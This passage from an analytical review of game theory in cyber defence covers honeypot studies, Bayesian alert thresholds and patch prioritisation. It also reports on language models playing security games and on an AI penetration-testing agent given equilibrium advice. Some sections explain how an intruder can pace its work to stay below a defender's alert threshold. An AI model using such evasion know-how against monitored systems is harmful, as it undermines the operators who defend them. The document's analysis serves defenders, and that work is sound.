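Veksler and colleagues conclude that defenders should conceal their predictions until a critical moment, but how they conceal them matters. Suppose that attacks succeed 70 per cent of the time against a defender that plays a fixed strategy for the first 30 rounds, and that the program then finds the best defence in half of the last 20. The fixed strategy allows six more successful attacks in the first 30 rounds than the equilibrium mixture would, and the predictions prevent only about two and a half in the last 20. A defender should therefore use a fixed strategy to conceal its predictions only if the later attacks would do much more damage than the early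 ones. Playing the equilibrium mixture until the critical moment allows no more successful attacks in the early rounds than playing it throughout.

### Attackers who choose from memory

Instance-based learning is a more detailed theory of how people learn from experience. It assumes that a person remembers individual cases, each made up of a situation, a choice and a result. The person then judges an option by averaging the results of similar past cases, giving more weight to those that come to mind easily, such as recent ones.

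Suppose a hacker has used a stolen password three times, gaining 10 the first time and nothing since. If the hacker's memory gives the oldest result a weight of 20 per cent and the two recent ones 30 and 50 per cent, the password seems to be worth only 2. The hacker would then switch to a method that reliably gains 3, even though the password's plain average is 3.3.

Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023), in *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, built a simulated attacker on this theory and compared it with an efficient attacker that followed a deterministic plan. Both tried to reach an important server in a network. The results suggested that the human-like attacker could be harder to defend against.

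The planned attacker takes an efficient route to a server, but this is not an equilibrium strategy, because a defender can learn to block an attacker who always takes the same steps. An attacker who learns from experience changes its behaviour when a method stops working. The result is therefore a reason to train defenders against varied opponents, but it doesn't show that human-like attackers do better than attackers who randomise optimally.

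### Human defenders have habits too

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) reversed the roles in *Bounded Reasoning*. They had 80 software and IT workers from Mechanical Turk defend a simulated cloud system against a program trained by reinforcement learning. In each of 40 rounds, the person chose one of six data stores to protect and the program chose one to attack. An attack succeeded only if the person had protected a different store. The score was the share of the data, weighted by value, that remained safe.

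After a successful defence, participants chose the same store again 27 per cent of the time in one version of the game and 36 per cent in the other. After a failed defence, they did so 8 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively. Choosing at random would give about 17 per cent. Automated defenders showed no comparable pattern.

Aref and colleagues consider this consistent with prospect theory, but they accept that a simple habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss would produce the same pattern. An attacker could exploit the pattern without knowing its cause. After a successful attack, the person will probably switch to protecting a different store, so the one they had just been protecting is a good target.

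Half the participants also saw forecasts of the attacker's likely moves. The forecasts came from cognitive hierarchy theory, an alternative to equilibrium that assumes players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent's reasoning, and a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent. The program played at level 0, and the forecasts gave the human defender the information needed to play at level 1.

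Participants who saw the forecasts protected 85.9 per cent of the data on average, compared with 85.3 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, and participants chose which version to join, so the result doesn't rule out a small benefit.

The score also leaves little room to show skill. If both sides chose at random, the attacker would hit an unprotected store five times in six, and each successful attack would take a sixth of the data on average, leaving 86.1 per cent safe. The human average was slightly lower, but people may still have done better than guessing, because the attacker made only about two-thirds of its choices at random in the first ten rounds and 8 per cent in the last ten. By then it could concentrate on valuable stores, and a defender who guessed would have lost more.

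### What intruders did on a decoy computer

Mechanical Turk workers are not criminals, and a few cents per success is a weak incentive. *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer, 2021) instead observes people who broke into a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers.

Schneider and colleagues began with a Bayesian game in which the attacker believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the computer is a decoy, and either attacks or gives up. A decoy can carry out the attacker's command, block it, or reply with an insult, which might provoke a human intruder into revealing something. The researchers estimated the payoffs themselves and solved the game with software. In the solution, the attacker always attacks and the decoy chooses each of its three responses a third of the time.

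The delivery robot checks at random to keep the attacker guessing. The decoy uses each of its three replies a third of the time, but it has no need to keep the attacker guessing, because attacking is always better for the attacker than giving up. The three replies must be worth the same to the decoy, so any other mixture of them would also be an equilibrium.

Schneider and colleagues ran three decoys in Amazon's cloud. One followed the solution, one used probabilities from an earlier machine-learning study, and the third carried out every command it could. Strong passwords and bans on repeated guesses kept out most automated attacks, and the researchers leaked the passwords online to attract human attackers.

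| Decoy | Sessions | Median length | Sessions with at most one command | Sessions with more than 200 commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game solution | 14 | 119 seconds | 7% | 14% |
| Machine-learning probabilities | 67 | 170 seconds | 22% | 16% |
| Carries out every command | 149 | 235 seconds | 34% | 2% |

The ordinary decoy held intruders longest, contrary to what Schneider and colleagues expected. The difference may be due to chance, because the decoy that followed the game solution had only 14 sessions. The decoys also cut sessions off after about 15 minutes, so it is unknown how long the most persistent intruders would have stayed.

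The decoys that blocked and insulted people had a larger share of very long command lists, but Schneider and colleagues found no session in which blocking or insulting revealed new information. One intruder, who probably accounted for nine sessions, usually just repeated a rejected command. Blocking and insulting may still have wasted intruders' time.

The clearest conflict with the model is that its attacker never gives up, whereas 66 of the 230 sessions ended with at most one command. Schneider and colleagues suggest that many visitors were merely curious whether the leaked passwords worked. If so, they behaved rationally, because they had what they wanted as soon as they logged in. We can't tell from a record of their behaviour whether they were irrational or the game had the wrong payoffs for them.

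### Language models as players

A language model could play either side of a security game, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will play an equilibrium strategy. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) tested models from four developers in two standard games. They varied the language of the instructions (English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin Chinese) and told each player it was either "cooperative" or "selfish".

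In the first game, two players each choose one of two options, and they play only once. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal odds. Some language models instead gave nearly the same answer every time under one set of conditions and varied their answers under another. When both players were "cooperative", they tended to choose different options, so the player who needed a match usually lost. GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models in English, Llama 3 did so in French, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in Arabic and Chinese.

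An opponent who knew these habits could exploit them. The size of the language effect is uncertain, though, because Proverbio and colleagues played each version only ten times. Even if both players chose perfectly at random, about a third of sets of ten would split seven to three or more unevenly.

The second game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players know when the game will end, the equilibrium is to betray every time, because nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one. The models mostly betrayed each other, but they cooperated more in English and when they didn't know the number of rounds. Two "cooperative" copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in English but received the highest penalties in the other four languages.

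These results are weak evidence about hacking. Proverbio and colleagues called the players "agent1" and "agent2" and didn't tell either to attack or defend. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a textbook problem that was probably in the models' training data. The methods section lists Gemini among the models, but the results cover Claude instead. Developers have since replaced all the models with more capable ones, which may play differently.

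In *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, Zhu (2025) formalizes his idea of building language models into the players' reasoning. The leader and follower reason through structured prompts, choose their moves with some randomness, and form conjectures about how the other will respond. His example is spearphishing, in which a sender writes a deceptive message for a particular recipient. The framework describes how language models might play, but an operator would still have to test a specific model to learn how it behaves.

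### Exploit the opponent or play safe?

In the game of four attacks, a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy loses half the rounds, even to an attacker who always makes the same choice. One reading of the experiments is that the defender could do better against such a predictable attacker. If the defender knows that Attack 1 is coming, Defence 1 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 15 per cent.

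The defender may, however, be wrong about the opponent. An attacker who expects Defence 1 will choose Attack 4 and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The accuracy the defender needs therefore depends on what the attacker does when the prediction is wrong. If the attacker then chooses at random among the other three attacks, Defence 1 does better than the equilibrium mixture once the prediction is right more than a quarter of the time. If the attacker always picks Attack 4 instead, the prediction must be right more than 53 per cent of the time. Many of Veksler and colleagues' participants fell between these two limits, so a defender would gain from predicting naive attackers but might lose against clever ones.

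A defender can also combine the two approaches, for example by using Defence 1 in a quarter of the rounds and the equilibrium mixture in the rest. An attacker who always chooses Attack 1 then succeeds about 41 per cent of the time, and one who always chooses Attack 4 succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A defender that is more confident in its prediction can use Defence 1 more often.

Accurate predictions need data, which are scarce early in a contest. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) compares two ways of learning from past attacks, using both simulated and human data. The usual method trains a neural network to predict attacks and then plans a defence from the predictions. The alternative trains the network directly on how well the resulting defence performs. In its experiments, the alternative did better when there were few attacks to learn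 from, and the usual method caught up as the data increased.

Equilibrium play is safe in the game of four attacks only because that game is zero-sum. The delivery robot's game isn't zero-sum, and checking at the equilibrium rate leaves the robot badly exposed to a hacker who attacks every time. Its safe choice is therefore to check everything.

The robot's commitment is also fragile if the hacker makes mistakes. In the quantal response model, the hacker chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(λ × payoff), so better options are more likely. At λ = 0 the hacker chooses every option with equal probability, and only a perfectly rational hacker, with an infinite λ, always chooses the best one.

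Suppose the robot commits to checking 61 per cent of commands, which deters a rational thief and gives the robot a payoff of −0.61. An error-prone thief with λ at 1 hardly notices the difference between −0.1 for attacking and 0 for refraining, and attacks 47.5 per cent of the time, which lowers the robot's payoff to −2.46. The best checking rate against this thief is about 90 per cent, which gives the robot −0.95. If the thief is rational, that rate gives the robot −0.90 instead of −0.61. The higher rate is the better choice if the operator thinks there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that the thief is error-prone.

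*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea of insurance to place decoys in simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines with real software flaws. It compares a standard Stackelberg plan, which assumes perfect rationality, with plans that assume a particular value of λ. The plans based on λ did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed value was badly wrong.

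In the game that Rahman and colleagues examine most closely, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. It comes mainly from how the standard plan treats ties. That plan leaves five machines equally attractive to the attacker and assumes, as is usual, that the attacker will choose the one best for the defender, which gives a payoff of −76.92. An attacker who chooses evenly among the five will sometimes hit one of the two machines where the defender's payoff is −78.2, so the average falls to about −77.4. With an older set of severity scores for the same flaws, the defender's payoff varies much more across the tied machines, and the standard plan does about 17 points worse than predicted.

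The protection also extended to other kinds of error. Rahman and colleagues tested one plan, with λ set at 2, against 18 attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules. It did better than the standard plan against 12 of them, about the same against two, and worse by at most 0.24 points against the other four, who concentrated on the single best target. Rahman and colleagues also claim gains of 46 to 175 per cent in a separate test of 25 settings, but gains that large are hard to reconcile with these small differences.

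No human took part in these simulations, and the suggested values of λ come from studies of physical security. The simulations support planning for attacker mistakes when an operator doesn't know how carefully the attacker chooses. An operator would need records of actual attacks to estimate how often real hackers make such mistakes.

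## How can a defender use these models while an attack is under way?

An operator who suspects a break-in has to decide whether an intruder is present, what the intruder wants, when to intervene and which weaknesses to fix first. A program can decide when to intervene by repeating a short calculation whenever an alert arrives. Choosing what to fix is harder, because attackers respond to repairs.

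### When do alerts justify action?

Suppose isolating a computer causes the operator a loss of 5 in interrupted work, and leaving an intruder undisturbed on it causes a loss of 20. The operator's belief, *b*, is the probability it gives to an intruder being there. The average loss is 20*b* if the computer stays connected, and 5 if it is isolated, whether or not there is an intruder. So the operator should isolate the computer when *b* is above 5/20, or 0.25.

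Bayes' rule gives the effect of each alert on *b*. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that an intruder is present divided by the probability that there is none. A belief of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. If alerts are four times as likely with an intruder as without one, each alert multiplies the odds by four. One alert raises the odds to 4 to 19, a belief of 0.17. A second raises them to 16 to 19, a belief of 0.46, at which point the operator should isolate the computer.

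A patient spy who copies a few files at a time leaves fainter traces. If an alert is only 1.5 times as likely when the spy is present, the operator needs five alerts.

| Alerts so far | Belief, alerts 4 times as likely | Belief, alerts 1.5 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2 | **0.46** | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.98 | **0.29** |

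The table ignores quiet hours, which are also evidence. Suppose the noisier intruder sets off an alert in 20 per cent of hours and a clean computer does so in 5 per cent. A quiet hour is less likely with an intruder (0.80 against 0.95), so it multiplies the odds of an intruder by about 0.84. If six quiet hours separate the two alerts, the belief that there is an intruder reaches only 0.23 and the operator should wait. Galinkin and colleagues' alert-counting defender, which never reset its count, would eventually have shut down a clean network. An operator who counts the quiet hours avoids this, because on a clean computer they lower the belief faster than false alerts raise it.

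The operator can also ask an analyst to check for an intruder before isolating. Suppose the check is quick and has a cost of 1. Isolation, with a cost of 5, follows only if the analyst finds someone, so the average cost is 1 + 5*b*. This is the lowest-cost option when *b* is between about 0.07 and 0.8. A single alert is enough to justify calling the analyst, and automatic isolation is best only when the evidence is very strong or nobody is available to look.

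### What does the intruder want?

The loss of 20 depends on the intruder's motive. Suppose four in five intruders are thieves who would cost the operator 20, and the fifth is a saboteur who would cost 100. The average loss is then 36, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to 5/36, or about 0.14. One alert is now enough to justify isolation. The operator can act without knowing which type of attacker it faces, and after two alerts isolation is right against either type.

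A wrong guess about an attacker's motive does harm when it changes the defender's response. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of NotPetya, a program that spread around the world in 2017. Security researchers at first took it for a version of Petya, a known type of ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. But NotPetya's makers had designed it to destroy data, not to earn money, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

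Bayes' rule multiplies the existing odds, so a defender who starts by giving destructive malware a probability of zero will still give it zero after any amount of evidence. A defender should therefore give some probability to every motive that would call for a different response, even motives that seem unlikely.

### An intruder who knows the threshold

An intruder who can see the alerts can calculate the operator's belief. After one alert the belief is 0.17, and a second alert would lead to isolation. The intruder can stop work for six hours while the belief falls, then resume.

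The operator is wrong to judge quiet hours as if intruders never paused. If intruders always pause after an alert, a quiet hour at that point is just as likely with an intruder as without one, so it shouldn't change the operator's belief about whether an intruder is present. The operator can't interpret the alerts without assuming something about the intruder's strategy, and the intruder's best strategy depends on how the operator interprets them, so the problem requires game theory as well as statistics.

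A slow, steady pace is harder to counter. If the intruder works in a random quarter of the hours, alerts occur in 8.75 per cent of hours, only 1.75 times the rate on a clean computer. Even an operator who knows this and updates correctly takes roughly ten times as long to reach the threshold as they would against an intruder who works constantly. By then the slow intruder has done more than twice as much work.

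The threshold still forces the intruder to choose between speed and secrecy. That helps against a thief whose stolen passwords will soon expire, but much less against a spy who can wait for months. Against the slow intruder in this example, the defender needs about a week of alerts to justify acting. Resetting the computer every few days, as in FlipIt, would usually remove the intruder sooner and does not depend on alerts.

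### Automated response when the model is wrong

Hammar and colleagues model this contest as a game that a program can play during an attack. The state is the number of servers the attacker controls. At each step, the attacker either waits or tries to take one more server, with a fixed chance of success. The defender either waits or runs a recovery, which cleans every server but interrupts service to customers.

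The defender sees only the alerts, while the attacker sees the alerts, the defender's past moves and the true state, so it can work out what the defender believes and pace the attack accordingly. Hammar and colleagues assume such a well-informed attacker because it fits an insider, because a defender generally doesn't know what an attacker can see, and because the assumption makes the game easier to solve. Their rule for updating the defender's belief includes the attacker's strategy, so the defender can allow for the possibility that a quiet period is only a pause in the attack.

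The defender loses more as more servers are compromised, and loses less from a recovery that removes a real intruder than from a needless one. Suppose the defender loses 1 per step while one server is compromised, 3 from a needless recovery and 0.5 from a useful one. If *b* is the probability that the server is compromised, the expected loss over the current step is *b* from waiting and 3 − 2.5*b* from recovering. A defender who considers only that step recovers the server only when *b* exceeds 0.86. But if the intruder would otherwise stay for ten steps, the expected loss from waiting is 10*b*, and the threshold falls to 0.24.

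Hammar and colleagues' program therefore looks ahead, using a method called rollout. It simulates the next few steps after each possible move, assumes a simpler strategy from then on, and picks the move with the lowest estimated loss. The program bases the simulation on its conjecture about the network and the opponent, and revises that conjecture as observations arrive. Hammar and colleagues prove that its conjectures will settle on the best-fitting models even if all the models it starts with are wrong.

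The best fit may still be poor. Suppose a program considers only two possibilities, an average of one alert an hour or five, when the true average is two. It will become almost certain that the average is one, the closer of the two, and will then respond as well as it can to the wrong rate. The steady state of the game is a version of what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given its conjecture, and that conjecture fits its observations as well as any other the player considers. Unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, this allows for players whose models are wrong.

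The simulated defenders described earlier were tested only in simulation. Hammar and colleagues also tested theirs on a digital twin, a working copy of a company's systems with 64 virtual servers, against ten kinds of programmed attack. They report that their defender adapted to changes in network traffic, and that it blocked a larger share of attack attempts and handled more customer requests than Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system. In their simulations, it settled on a strategy faster than current reinforcement learning methods.

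These are real gains on an emulated network, but the game is simple. It assumes that a recovery always removes the attacker completely, which was not true of the hijacked robot whose software could block a reset. The game is also zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, even when the loss comes from a needless recovery. That may be true of a saboteur, but a data thief gains nothing when the service is interrupted.

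### Which flaws should the defender fix first?

A defender under attack usually knows of more flaws than it has time to fix. Two public scores help it choose which to fix. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use it in the near future. *Ties at the Top* (2026) compares the two by using each to select the same number of flaws for analysts to examine, then checking the selections against a US government list of flaws that attackers later used. Ties can greatly affect the comparison, because if 50 flaws share the top score and analysts have time for only 20, the score gives them no way to choose among the 50.

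Checking a rule against later attacks is a fair test of a forecast, but it assumes the same attacks would have happened whatever the defender fixed. Suppose a defender can repair only one of two flaws. Attackers have used flaw A in 80 per cent of attacks, with a loss of 4 each time, and flaw B in the other 20 per cent, with a loss of 10 each time.

| Rule | Repairs | Average loss if attackers don't respond | Average loss if all attackers respond |
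|---|---|---|---|
| Fix what attackers use most | A | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 10 |
| Fix what would do most damage | B | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 4 |

Repairing the more popular flaw, A, is better if blocked attackers give up, but repairing the more damaging flaw, B, is better if enough of them switch to the other flaw. If a fraction *x* of blocked attackers switch, the losses are 2 + 8*x* after repairing A and 3.2 + 0.8*x* after repairing B, so repairing B is better once more than one in six switch.

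How much attackers respond to a defender's actions depends on who they are. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies with the same tool won't change it because one company has installed a patch, so a score such as EPSS is a sensible guide to what that company should fix first. An intruder who has chosen a particular company and is already inside its network will try another flaw if the first is patched. An intruder can also look up the same scores as the defender, expect the defender to fix the flaws at the top of the list, and start with the ones just below them.

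In *CyGATE*, Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025) compared patching rules against simulated attackers, including one that updates its beliefs after each of the defender's moves. For example, if this attacker tries to exploit a flaw and fails, it judges that the defender has probably fixed the flaw and looks for another route. The network has office computers, a public web server and industrial controllers, and the attacks imitate those of the hacking group APT3, also called Gothic Panda.

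Four of the defenders follow fixed rules. The fifth, CyGATE, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weight it gives to severity, the likelihood of exploitation, the value of the machine and the cost of the patch. It also uses a language model to look up current reports on attackers' methods. The table gives each defender's averages over 100 runs. The value minus cost column is calculated from the two columns before it.

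| Rule | Value protected | Spent on patches | Value minus cost | Runs with nothing compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 | 7% |
| Severity and likely exploitation | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 | 6% |
| Value of the machine | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 | 11% |
| Risk removed per dollar | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 | 7% |
| CyGATE | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 | 21% |

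CyGATE protected the most value and prevented every compromise in nearly twice as many runs as the next best rule. But it spent almost twice as much on patches as the simple rule of protecting the most valuable machines. When those costs are subtracted from the value protected, the simple rule comes out $261 ahead. Jiang and colleagues list value minus cost among their measures and give CyGATE's figure, but they don't make this comparison.

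The program's training may explain some of the spending, because a quarter of its reward depended on how many patches it applied. It learned to patch even where patching wasn't worth the money. An operator for whom any intrusion would be a disaster might still prefer CyGATE. The ranking of the rules against attackers who respond depends on both the attackers and the operator's payoffs.

### A flaw that both sides can use

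A defender may find a flaw in software that its opponent also uses. It can repair its own copy, but publishing a patch would show the opponent where the flaw is. It could also keep the flaw secret or use it to attack. Intelligence agencies face this choice, and the US National Security Agency says it discloses 91 per cent of the previously unknown flaws it finds.

Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, model it as a contest between two players who can both attack and defend. In each round, a player who knows of the flaw can attack, publish a patch or hold the flaw in reserve. The game treats disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch as the same move. Each option has a drawback:

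- An attack may teach the victim how to carry it out. If the victim detects the attack, it can copy the method and use it against the attacker, which Bao and colleagues call a ricochet.
- A patch shows the opponent what was wrong. The opponent can then build an attack from it and use it on any machine that still lacks the patch.
- A secret gets less valuable with time, because the opponent may find the same flaw. If the opponent has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in each round, the probability that it knows is 41 per cent after five rounds and 65 per cent after ten.

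Neither player can see whether the other has found the flaw, so each keeps a belief about it, as the operator does about an intruder. Once one player publishes a patch, the uncertainty largely disappears. Bao and colleagues prove that the other player should then attack as soon as it can and continue until patching is complete, because there is no longer a secret to protect.

In one example, a player who patches quickly faces one who patches slowly. The quick player has more to lose, because its attacks gain only 1 per round while the slow player's gain 20. The slow player also detects and copies 90 per cent of attacks, so if the quick player attacked at once, it would gain 1 and probably give its opponent an attack worth 20 per round. The quick player's best strategy is to publish the patch, repair its own machines, and attack two rounds later, while many of the opponent's machines are still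 exposed.

In another example, both players publish the flaw as soon as they find it, and neither ever attacks. This contradicts *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, which, according to Bao and colleagues, concluded that at least one player will always attack. That paper also studied players who can both attack and defend, as a national cyber command can, but its game allowed each player a single choice. Even in the longer game, both players attack until the end if neither can copy an attack, and one player attacks if the other patches too slowly.

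The paper's formulas are not entirely reliable. It defines one quantity as the share of machines already patched, then multiplies the attacker's gain by it, so the gain would increase as more machines were patched. Bao and colleagues must have meant the share still unpatched. They assume that both players know each other's skills and that neither pretends to be weaker than it is.

### Replaying the 2016 contest between hacking machines

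Bao and colleagues tested the model on the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team entered an autonomous system that had to find flaws in a set of programs, attack its rivals' copies and patch its own. The final lasted 95 rounds. Shellphish, which finished third, attacked and patched as soon as it could. The researchers chose Shellphish because this simple approach made its technical skill easy to estimate.

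Researchers estimated the players' abilities from the early rounds, then calculated what Shellphish would have scored if it had followed the model in the later rounds.

| Team | Score in the whole contest |
|---|---|
| First place | 270,042 |
| Shellphish, using the model | 268,543 |
| Second place | 262,036 |
| Shellphish, as played | 254,452 |

The improvement of about 5.5 per cent would have moved Shellphish to second place, which paid $250,000 more. In a separate replay of only the last rounds, using estimates from the first 80 rounds, the model raised the team's score on five of eleven programs and did not change its score on the other six.

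At least some of the gain came from removing patches. A patch can slow a program down or break part of it, and the contest deducted points for that. After one round with a patch in place, the modified Shellphish could measure the deduction exactly, and it withdrew the patch if the deduction was greater than the expected loss from attacks.

The replay gives only an estimate, though an encouraging one, because it kept the rivals' moves as they were in 2016. The recalculated score leaves out attacks that rivals could have made on an exposed program after noticing a missing patch. Bao and colleagues also had to simplify their model by treating all the other teams as one opponent and, because the contest wasn't zero-sum, solving for the current round only. The model's main test therefore lacked much of the look-ahead that distinguishes it from earlier models.

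### Giving a security agent the equilibrium

The systems in the 2016 contest followed rules their programmers had written in advance. Language-model agents can now carry out much of the same work. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried to improve one such agent by giving it game-theoretic advice while it worked. Most of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent.

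The method builds on a game called Cut-the-Rope, which *Game theoretic APT defense* (2023) tested earlier in a study of robots. In the game, an attacker is already in the network, at a point the defender can't see, and moves towards a target. The defender inspects one place at a time and hopes to cut the attacker off.

Using the game normally requires an expert to draw an attack graph, a map of the steps that could lead an intruder to the target. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead have a language model draw it from the agent's own logs. A conventional program then solves the game in under five milliseconds, and a language model writes a short summary of the likely routes and weak points. The system adds this summary to the agent's instructions and repeats the process after about every 80 tool uses. Each update runs while the agent keeps working and takes less than a minute, which is fast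 enough for a live attack.

The graphs contained 70 to 90 per cent of the points that human experts had marked in five exercises. The effect on the agent's performance is less certain. In 44 attempts to break into a practice system through the Shellshock flaw, the success rate rose from 20.0 to 42.9 per cent with the summaries. Those rates are consistent with three successes in 15 attempts and six in 14. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the summaries almost one time in five.

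It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from game theory. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a 20.0 per cent success rate without any summary, but elsewhere they report the same rate with summaries that a simple template produced from the same equilibrium. If both figures are right, the equilibrium helped only when a language model interpreted it, and a language model's interpretation of the graph alone might have helped as much.

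These attempts measured only attack, but the agents also played matches in which each side attacked the other while protecting its own system. A team whose attacking and defending agents shared one graph won 52.4 per cent of matches and lost 28.6 per cent against a team without guidance. Against a team whose two agents had separate graphs, it won 55 per cent and lost 15 per cent. Each comparison used a single exercise, but the results suggest that attackers and defenders on the same side should share information, which would be useful advice even without an equilibrium.

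### Equilibrium odds are not a forecast

An example from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues shows how easily a defender could misuse such advice. An intruder can reach the target either through a database or by uploading a file and moving laterally through the network. The example gives each side's equilibrium choices.

| Route | Attacker uses it | Defender inspects it |
|---|---|---|
| Through the database | 67% | 33% |
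| Through the file upload | 33% | 67% |

The attacker reaches the target 3.5 per cent of the time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the database route as the most likely one, yet the defender puts twice as much effort into the other route.

As with the delivery robot, the explanation is that each player's odds depend on the other's payoffs. The numbers would fit a game in which inspecting the right route always stops the attacker, while an uninspected attack succeeds 5.2 per cent of the time through the database and 10.8 per cent through the file upload. The file upload is the better route for the attacker, so the defender watches it more closely, and the attacker mostly avoids it as a result.

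The defender should use the odds in its own column, which limit the attacker to a 3.5 per cent success rate on either route. The attacker's 67 per cent for the database is part of the same equilibrium, and it gives no reason to expect two-thirds of real hackers to choose that route. If the defender treated it as a forecast and moved all its inspections to the database, the intruder could use the file upload every time and succeed in 10.8 per cent of attempts, about three times the equilibrium rate.

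### When the payoffs are wrong

Even the defender's own odds are only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them. Cut-the-Rope normally uses the probability that an attacker gets from one point to the next. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replace it with a score based on how many messages, how much text and how much money the agent needed to reach a flaw. The formula gives higher scores to flaws that took less effort, although their paper is inconsistent about whether a high score means more effort or less. A flaw 20 messages further on in a log of 101 messages gets 1 − 19/100, or 0.81, on the message part of the score. The score measures how quickly their agent found something, and a human intruder may find different things easy.

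An error in the payoffs matters only while the operator's belief is between the wrong threshold and the right one. Suppose the operator really loses 60, not 20, to an undisturbed intruder, so the right threshold is about 0.08 instead of 0.25. After one alert, an operator who uses 0.25 leaves the computer connected and expects to lose 3.5 on average. The true average loss is 10.4, about twice the loss from isolating the computer. After two alerts, the operator isolates the computer with either threshold, so the error makes no difference.

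Errors about the opponent's payoffs can be much worse, because the opponent acts on the true ones. The delivery robot's operator checked 61 per cent of commands, which deterred a thief who gained 6 from a successful attack and gave the robot a payoff of −0.61. If the thief really gains 8, an attack is worth 8 × 0.39 − 4 × 0.61, or about 0.7, to the thief. The thief then attacks every time, and the robot's payoff falls to −4.5.

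An operator can look for such errors before an attack by repeating the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values. For the robot, a 70 per cent checking rate, which includes a safety margin, would have deterred this thief too.
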